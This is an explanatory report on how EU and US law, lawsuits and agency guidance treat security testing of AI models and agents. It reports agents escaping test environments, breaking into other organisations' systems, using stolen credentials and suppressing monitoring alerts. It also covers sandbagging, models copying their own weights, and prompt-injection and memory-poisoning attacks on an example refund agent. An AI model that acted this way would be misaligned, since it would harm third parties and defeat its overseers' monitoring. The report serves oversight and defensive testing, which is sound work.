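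A model doesn't need outside evaluators if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model, the model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. The exemption saves work on minor variants, but it relies heavily on the benchmarks being good enough to detect a dangerous improvement.

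The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. Under one arrangement that earns a presumption of compliance, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines this commitment and includes a detailed checklist for allocating responsibility.

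### What makes an evaluation good enough

The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" from evaluations, which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

**Internal validity** means the result is as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. A company can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and close reading of what the model did. It should also keep the test questions out of the training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

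**External validity** means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. For example, if a model can break into an unmonitored practice network, that result may exaggerate the danger to a bank with a security team. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, so that readers can judge how far to trust the result.

**Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions. A company can have outsiders repeat the evaluation, or give the AI Office secure access to the data and code.

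For agents, these aims can conflict. If an agent browses the live web during a test, the pages may change before anyone repeats it. A frozen copy of the web solves that problem but makes the test less realistic. The Code doesn't rank the three aims, so the company has to decide how much realism to give up and defend the choice.

Under the Code, testers should also normally have at least 20 business days for an evaluation, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

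### Drawing out a model's full abilities

Testers can easily underestimate a model. A model that fails to write a working attack in a single reply may succeed if it can run its code, read the error message and try again 50 times. The Code calls the work of finding out what a model can do "model elicitation" and requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for it. These include giving the model more computing time, better scaffolding and more tools, rewriting its instructions, and training it further.

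The Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the company's own risk scenarios. Tests must also at least match the conditions in which the company expects customers to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding or tools. If customers will run the model inside agents that can execute code, testing it only as a chatbot is not enough.

Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly on it (sandbagging). They should look for software bugs and refusals that lower the score. A model that refuses a hacking task may still be able to do it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

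The Model Report must compare the risks of the fully elicited model with the risks once safeguards are in place. The gap shows how much the company's case depends on the safeguards. If the case depends on them heavily, the Code requires more thorough testing of them. Independent external evaluators must also carry out evaluations unless an exemption applies.

### The attacker that security must withstand

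The cybersecurity commitment is about keeping the model out of the wrong hands. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The minimum includes insiders and a defined outside group:

- roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- working for several months with a total budget of up to €1 million for the operation;
- with major attack infrastructure already in place, but no existing access to the company.

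Over six months, €1 million comes to under €17,000 per person per month, which is the budget of a well-funded criminal group. The definition excludes states, which can spend far more, but the Code also tells companies to include other attackers they expect, given what their models can do. A company whose model would interest a foreign intelligence service should therefore prepare for a better-funded attacker, though the Code gives no figures for one.

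The figures date from July 2025, and capable AI agents have probably increased what an attacker can do with €1 million. A company that still plans for ten people working by hand may meet the minimum as written but underestimate the attackers it now faces.

The Code counts AI models among possible insiders, since a model could try to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage another model's training. Companies must therefore run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and check training data for tampering. They must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and, at least every six months, review who and what can access them. They must test these defences through frequent red-teaming and, where in-house expertise is inadequate, outside security reviews. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same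 objective.

### What "appropriate" requires

The Code uses the word "appropriate" throughout. Its glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it relies on best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

"Best practice" is the method that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" goes further and means the forefront of research, governance and technology. Suppose a university team publishes a much better way to measure hacking ability. A company still using the old method months later might be following best practice if its competitors do the same, but it would have trouble calling that method state of the art.

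The distinction between best practice and the state of the art matters because the companies themselves determine best practice, so the standard would be low if they all tested badly. The state of the art is harder for them to keep low, since outside researchers can advance it. The Code requires at least the state of the art for evaluations, elicitation and risk modelling. According to its recitals, other measures will often need to reach that level to be appropriate, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

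A signatory must also keep a justification for each method it relies on to show that it follows the Code, and give it to the AI Office on request. The justification is needed because the Code prescribes no particular test. The drafters listed examples of evaluation methods, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, but any test they required could be out of date within months. The AI Office therefore has to ask why a company chose its method over the alternatives.

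The same flexibility lets a company use a cheaper new method if the company can show that the results are at least as good. This makes more work for the regulator, which has to assess each company's reasoning case by case. Some of that work could move to the Signatory Taskforce, a group that the AI Office chairs to help companies apply the Code consistently.

### A code for models that also considers systems

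The chapter applies to providers of models, not to AI systems, according to its second recital. Under the same recital, signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software around the model, and the computing power available when it runs. These affect what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

A company that sells its own agent must also monitor the model as part of that agent after release. It must document what it knows about how others build the model into their systems, and update the Model Report if those uses change materially. The Code's examples of safeguards include methods for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify them and tools to monitor incidents.

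None of this requires the model provider to test the refund agent. The provider should foresee that customers will connect its model to email and payment tools, but it has no duty to check whether this retailer capped its refunds.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", which the Code turns into days. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

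| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

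The company must report an incident once a link between the model and the harm is reasonably likely, even if it isn't certain. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed.

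The Code requires signatories to make it easier for customers and others to report incidents, and to keep their own incident records for at least five years. It can't require a retailer that hasn't signed it to keep records of what its agent did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

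The European Commission has formal powers to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 92*, its requests for access to a model must state the purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow access as deep as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluation to keep the tests confidential. The tests would lose much of their value if the company could study them and train its model to pass. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months.

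In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. It needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine at €15 million or, for companies with annual worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly, fails to take a measure the Commission requested, or refuses access to a model. A company could therefore be fined for a misleading answer even if its model is safe. Departing from the Code is not itself grounds for a fine, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the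 amount.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years after the conduct to impose the fine, though each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does, because judging each company's choice of methods takes staff with enough expertise to make that choice themselves. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the responsible unit had 36 people in late July. A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone, and for pay and recruitment methods competitive enough to attract people from the leading AI companies.

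The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers.

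Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* (2026) summarises the questions. The Commission wanted evidence of how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked what they had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations, so showing that they had commissioned an outside test would not have been enough.

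Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer the security questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies received requests on safety, security and training. Nemko Digital says the requests to more than 30 companies were a separate set on copyright, and that only selected developers received the security questions. Mätzler's account may explain the difference, if a large group received general questions and the few providers with systemic-risk models also received the security questions.

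The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September, a spokesperson said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The remark followed incidents in which agents under test broke into other organisations' systems.

By mid-October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about those incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the rules. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

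*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions the Commission put to the two companies, either in those requests or in a later round. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged full enforcement. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

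Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. Any case may therefore depend partly on whether the Act covers models still in testing.

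## United States law: published commitments, reasonable care and enforcement

No US federal statute requires companies to test AI agents for security, but many must do so anyway. Some states require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. After an accident, courts consider whether the developer took reasonable care, and financial regulators expect banks to test whatever they connect to their systems. The firm behind the refund agent pays to use another company's model and is too small to be covered by the state laws on frontier models, so its main legal concerns are its contracts and lawsuits.

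### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

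A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and checks whether a model has reached them;
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including a model that gets around oversight.

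None of this prescribes a test. The company only has to describe its approach, but it must then comply with what it has written. If a company promises in its framework to do two weeks of red-teaming before each release, and stops after three days to meet a launch date, it has broken state law. A competitor that never made that promise could lawfully test for three days. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for these violations, up to $1 million for each one.

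This gives companies a reason to promise little. The act partly counters that by requiring them to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part, so a weak programme is at least visible. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years.

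A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A hijacked customer-service agent falls far short of this threshold.

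SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, but under SB 53 a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe counts only if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer needn't report deception that occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Several of the 2026 escapes happened during evaluations, so developers have some room to argue that the duty didn't apply.

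The act was deliberately weak. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch", and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits. After the incidents of summer 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety plans that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

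Newsom also signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations and the other creates a register of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits after that date. His office called the laws the first in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

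### New York, Texas and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for developers to register with the state.

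New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration and incident reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. Illinois has its own act, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch expects to take effect in 2027.

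Texas law encourages testing but does not require it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain intentional abuses, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company accused of a violation has a defence if it discovered the violation through adversarial testing. It also has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review while substantially following the generative AI profile of NIST's risk management framework or another recognised framework. Following a framework is not enough if the company did not discover the violation. The Attorney General must give the company 60 days to fix the violation before suing.

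The defence is of very little use to the refund agent's maker. Being easy to trick isn't one of the abuses that Texas law bans, so the maker has no violation to defend against.

Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect in its original form, was closer to the European rules. It would have required companies that made or used high-risk systems, including systems that sort job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company would have had a defence if it found a violation through adversarial testing, cured it, and followed a recognised risk framework. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027.

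Federal law could still override state law (pre-emption), and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In November 2026 New York was still preparing to enforce its act. AI executives met Trump in late September to endorse a federal policy that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale, though OpenAI had urged Congress earlier that month to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua.

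### How a court judges reasonable care

A person who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that the developer did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this failure caused the harm. Security testing matters for the second point.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

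B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, P stands for the reduction.

Suppose a hostile email could make the refund agent send its customer records to a stranger. Testing for this and fixing what the test finds would cost $20,000 and cut the chance of a leak from 10% to 2% a year. If a leak would do $1 million of harm, the precaution avoids $80,000 of expected harm a year, and a company that skipped it would look careless. Real cases are rarely this clear, mostly because nobody knows P, the probability of harm. But adversarial testing is one of the few ways to estimate P for an agent, so a developer that never tested would struggle to argue that the risk seemed small.

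A company can be liable for negligence even if its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost two barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather reports. Most tug operators didn't supply radios either, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Courts may apply the same reasoning to AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

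Most evidence of care can help either side:

| Evidence | For the developer | For the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | It looked for the weakness competently | It found the weakness and released the agent anyway |
| Published safety policy | It had a sensible plan and followed it | It promised a precaution and skipped it |
| Official guidance or a standard | It did what experts recommend | The danger and the remedy were public knowledge |
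| Industry practice | It did what careful competitors do | Competitors did more, or the whole industry did too little |

Complying with a statute usually helps the developer but doesn't prove that it took reasonable care. SB 53 provides that its duties apply in addition to any others. Violating a safety statute can count heavily against a company if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Courts generally don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, since companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. If the developer of the refund agent caps refunds after a fraud, the claimant therefore generally can't use the cap to prove negligence.

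American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly between companies that have a contract. In the running example, the retailer's claim over stolen refunds would therefore probably depend on what the software firm promised in their contract. If the contract promised "industry-standard security testing", both sides would have to argue about what that means for an agent.

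### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, both the company and the foundation, over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the platform. No court has ruled on the allegations.

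Bonta's central claim is that the attack was foreseeable. In the complaint he alleges that OpenAI:

- had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it knew the danger;
- deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

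The second allegation is weaker than it sounds, because testers are expected under the European code to use the least protected version of a model. The other allegations matter more, because a company that removes protections has to compensate with isolation and monitoring. If the logs show that agents were outside the test environment weeks before the July attack and nobody responded, OpenAI will have difficulty calling the attack a surprise.

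Bonta did not bring a negligence claim. The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, an online summary of the complaint, sets out how the state applies them:

**Deception.** OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but the state says it failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also counts the agents' use of stolen or false credentials as deceptive conduct.

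**Unfairness.** OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. This comes closest to an ordinary claim of carelessness.

**Public nuisance.** The break-ins interfered with other people's property, and the continuing practices endanger everyone in California with a device connected to the internet.

The complaint's title page does not mention SB 53, although that act has higher penalties and the Attorney General enforces it. The complaint doesn't explain the omission. A possible reason is that a failure to report a critical safety incident would be hard to prove under SB 53's definitions, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The older unfair competition law has no such threshold and covers misleading statements on any subject.

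Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the financial penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the more than 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be about $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, which could mean a far larger total for a company with OpenAI's audience. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders to change how the company works. The orders may matter more than the money, since they could turn a general duty to test safely into specific instructions. However, Vinyas finds the request "somewhat underspecified", so the judge would have to supply much of the detail.

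Much of the evidence concerns disclosure. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI has told his office of more than 80 losses of control during tests. Xinhua reports that the company had made only 27 public. A company might reasonably decide that a brief, harmless escape isn't worth publishing, so the figures alone don't show dishonesty. But OpenAI will need records that explain why it didn't publish the rest.

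Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. In the complaint, he says the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

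OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

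His first point resembles the tugboat owners' defence in 1932 and has the same weakness. It is more persuasive against the charge of deception, provided OpenAI had told the public about the problem. The second point mainly concerns what happened after July, so it is more relevant to whether the court needs to issue orders than to whether OpenAI was careful beforehand.

Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, such as its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. He would have had less to quote if OpenAI had been more secretive. If courts treat frank reporting mainly as an admission, other developers will publish less, although the alleged gap between 80 and 27 shows that staying quiet also carries legal risk.

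### Other suits over the same incidents

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents beyond the Hugging Face attack, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups ask for court orders, not damages. They may have trouble obtaining them because private claimants under this law, unlike the Attorney General, must show that they lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice.

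Eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare them with earlier suits against Meta over its treatment of young users. The suits are mostly about ChatGPT's users. Vinyas, who compares them with suits by Florida and Texas, says that in most of these cases the states allege that OpenAI hid the agent incidents from its customers, and in most they also call the unsafe testing itself unfair. Some of the states want OpenAI to stop evaluating or developing new models until third parties have verified its safeguards. A court that agreed would be ordering independent testing, which the California legislature decided not to require in SB 53.

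Florida has also pleaded negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case mainly concerns harm from chatbot conversations, but a ruling on the care an AI developer owes would probably influence cases about agents too.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing the United States has to a national regulator of security promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

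A developer that advertises its AI agent with "every release tested against prompt injection" but skips testing one release has probably deceived its customers, even if nobody attacks. Without such a promise, a developer can still act unfairly if it exposes customers to a serious attack that it could have prevented at little expense. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which arose after hackers broke into a hotel chain's systems three times, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can use its unfairness power against poor cybersecurity.

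Three years later, another appeals court limited what the FTC can order. The agency had told LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patient data, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court threw out the order because the order didn't specify what LabMD had to do or stop doing. Any FTC order about agents would therefore have to be fairly specific, for example by requiring a test of each new version and naming the attacks it must include. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek substantial penalties if the company breaks an order, and these orders often last 20 years.

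In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The agency is gathering evidence and hasn't accused either company of breaking the law. The subjects of the document request suggest that it will compare what the companies said about their safeguards with what they knew.

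### Voluntary tests of hacking ability

The federal government also offers to test models itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to measure whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House had completed the framework by early August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government aims to assess models before wide release, and that it invites companies to take part but can't compel them.

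These tests cover attacks by a model, not the hijacking of an agent, but they could still affect a company's legal position. A developer that takes part and learns that its model can break into corporate networks will find it hard to argue that a later break-in was unforeseeable. A developer that declines may have to explain to a jury why it refused a government test. If a developer advertises its participation, the FTC can check that claim.

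### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have the firmest testing duties, although the rules rarely mention agents. Federal security guidelines require banks to test their key controls regularly. Independent outsiders, or staff who don't run the security programme, must conduct or review the tests. New York's cybersecurity regulation requires most firms it covers to conduct penetration tests from both inside and outside their systems at least once a year. They must also update their risk assessment every year, and whenever a change in their business or technology materially changes their risk.

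Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior New York regulator applied that last rule to AI in September 2026, telling banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model can itself call for an updated assessment. A bank may therefore have to reassess its defences when a company it has never dealt with releases a model that is better at hacking.

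By October, supervisors in the United States and Europe were also looking at banks' own agents. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists the supervisors' concerns as the agents themselves, the safeguards against cyberattack, and banks' ability to recover from a serious disruption. Recovery is easy to overlook in a security test. If an agent approves several thousand wrong payments overnight, the bank needs a way to stop it, identify the payments and keep operating while staff reverse them, and it can rehearse all of this beforehand.

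Supervisors can also expect firms to follow guidance that isn't law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding, but that NIST frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what large customers require from suppliers. A software firm that sells an agent to a bank may therefore first encounter NIST's recommendations in its contract with the bank.

A similar rule, the FTC's Safeguards Rule, covers financial businesses outside banking, including retailers that issue their own credit cards. Those with data on at least 5,000 consumers must run a penetration test every year and scan for known weaknesses every six months, unless they monitor their systems continuously. If the retailer in the running example launched a store card and let its refund agent see cardholders' accounts, the agent would become part of the system the retailer has to test.

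## Official guidance and standards written for agents

European and American law mostly tells developers to test, or to take reasonable care, without saying which attacks to try on an agent. Cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and a volunteer security group have published more practical advice. None of it binds a private company by itself, but it would give the firm behind the refund agent a fair idea of what to attack, restrict and write down.

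### The main documents and their status

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), a co-author, announced it on 1 May 2026. The guidance has separate advice for designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent, so a software firm and its customer can each find the advice that applies to them.

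MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced IMDA's framework on 22 January and described it as the first in the world to guide companies comprehensively on deploying agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA updated it on 20 May with case studies and new practices, including some for groups of agents and for agents bought from other firms. IMDA calls the framework a "living document", so a contract that refers to it should name the version. The January version refers readers to an addendum on agents by Singapore's cyber agency, CSA, for security detail, but the addendum was then a consultation draft.

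ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) as a formal European standard on 8 December 2025. The standard grew out of a voluntary British code. ETSI gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The standard covers AI systems in general and has no provisions specific to agents.

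EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, though the draft prEN 18282 is meant to become one. The Estonian standards body EVS's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind EN 304 223. Following the standard may well make a company's product safer, but it gives the company no presumption of conformity.

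The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that relies on volunteers, publishes a list of ten security risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024. OWASP also publishes a separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*.

### What the tests should cover

IMDA begins with whether the agent does its job. Its January version suggests four things to test, which for the refund agent could look like this:

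- **Task execution:** the customer with the broken kettle gets €40 back.
- **Policy compliance:** the agent passes a €900 claim to an employee, as the retailer's rules require.
- **Tool calling:** the agent looks up the order before it pays, and enters the right amount.
- **Robustness:** when the payment company's server returns an error, the agent doesn't pay twice.

An agent could pass all four with honest customers and still obey instructions hidden in an email. IMDA does expect a company's security team to carry out regular red-teaming. It also recommends assessing risks with taint tracing, which maps every route untrusted data can take through the system. In the refund agent, a customer's email reaches the model directly, but part of it might also end up in the order notes, which another agent reads overnight. A tester with this map would know to plant hostile text in both the email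 and the order notes.

IMDA also recommends testing the whole workflow as well as the final answer, because an agent that sends a correct reply may have opened another customer's file while preparing it. Testers should repeat each test and vary the wording slightly. An ordinary program can check tool calls, since details such as the amount and card number are either right or wrong. A person or another model has to assess the agent's reasoning. The test environment should resemble the live one as closely as possible, although IMDA warns against giving an unproven agent tools that affect the real world.

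The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put more weight on attackers and on the agent's own misbehaviour. They want developers to base test scenarios on a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how. Developers should then vary the agent's tools, its underlying model, its degree of autonomy, the presence of other agents and the timing of the test. Timing matters because an agent may behave better when there are signs that it is being tested.

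The agencies also recommend sampling many responses to the same prompt. A fraudster can send the refund agent a hundred versions of an email and needs only one to work, so a tester who tries each email once will underestimate the danger. The agencies advise operators to check regularly whether the agent can get around its monitors, input filters and human approval steps. For systems with several agents, they suggest attacking the agents as a group or using "chaos testing", which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest is affected.

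Some of the agencies' scenarios translate directly into tests. In one, a company gives a scheduling component broad access to its support system at start-up, and the system keeps relying on that permission after an attacker takes over the component. A tester can check for this flaw by withdrawing a permission mid-session and seeing whether the agent can still use it. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on how the model happens to respond.

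OWASP's lists are useful for choosing which attacks to test. The 2025 list puts prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. The list for agents starts with attackers redirecting an agent's goals, and also includes misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, poisoned memory and failures that spread between agents.

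Poisoned memory shows why agents need their own list. Suppose a hostile email gets the refund agent to store a note saying a certain customer qualifies for refunds of any size. A week later, the customer asks for €2,000 in a message with nothing suspicious in it, and the agent pays. A test that resets the agent's memory after every email would miss this.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that OWASP's 2025 list concentrates on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents, and they include the newer list in their further reading. A supplier that claims to have "tested against the OWASP Top 10" should therefore say which list it used. It should also say how thoroughly it tested, because the claim would be technically true even if it had made only one weak attempt for each of the ten risks.

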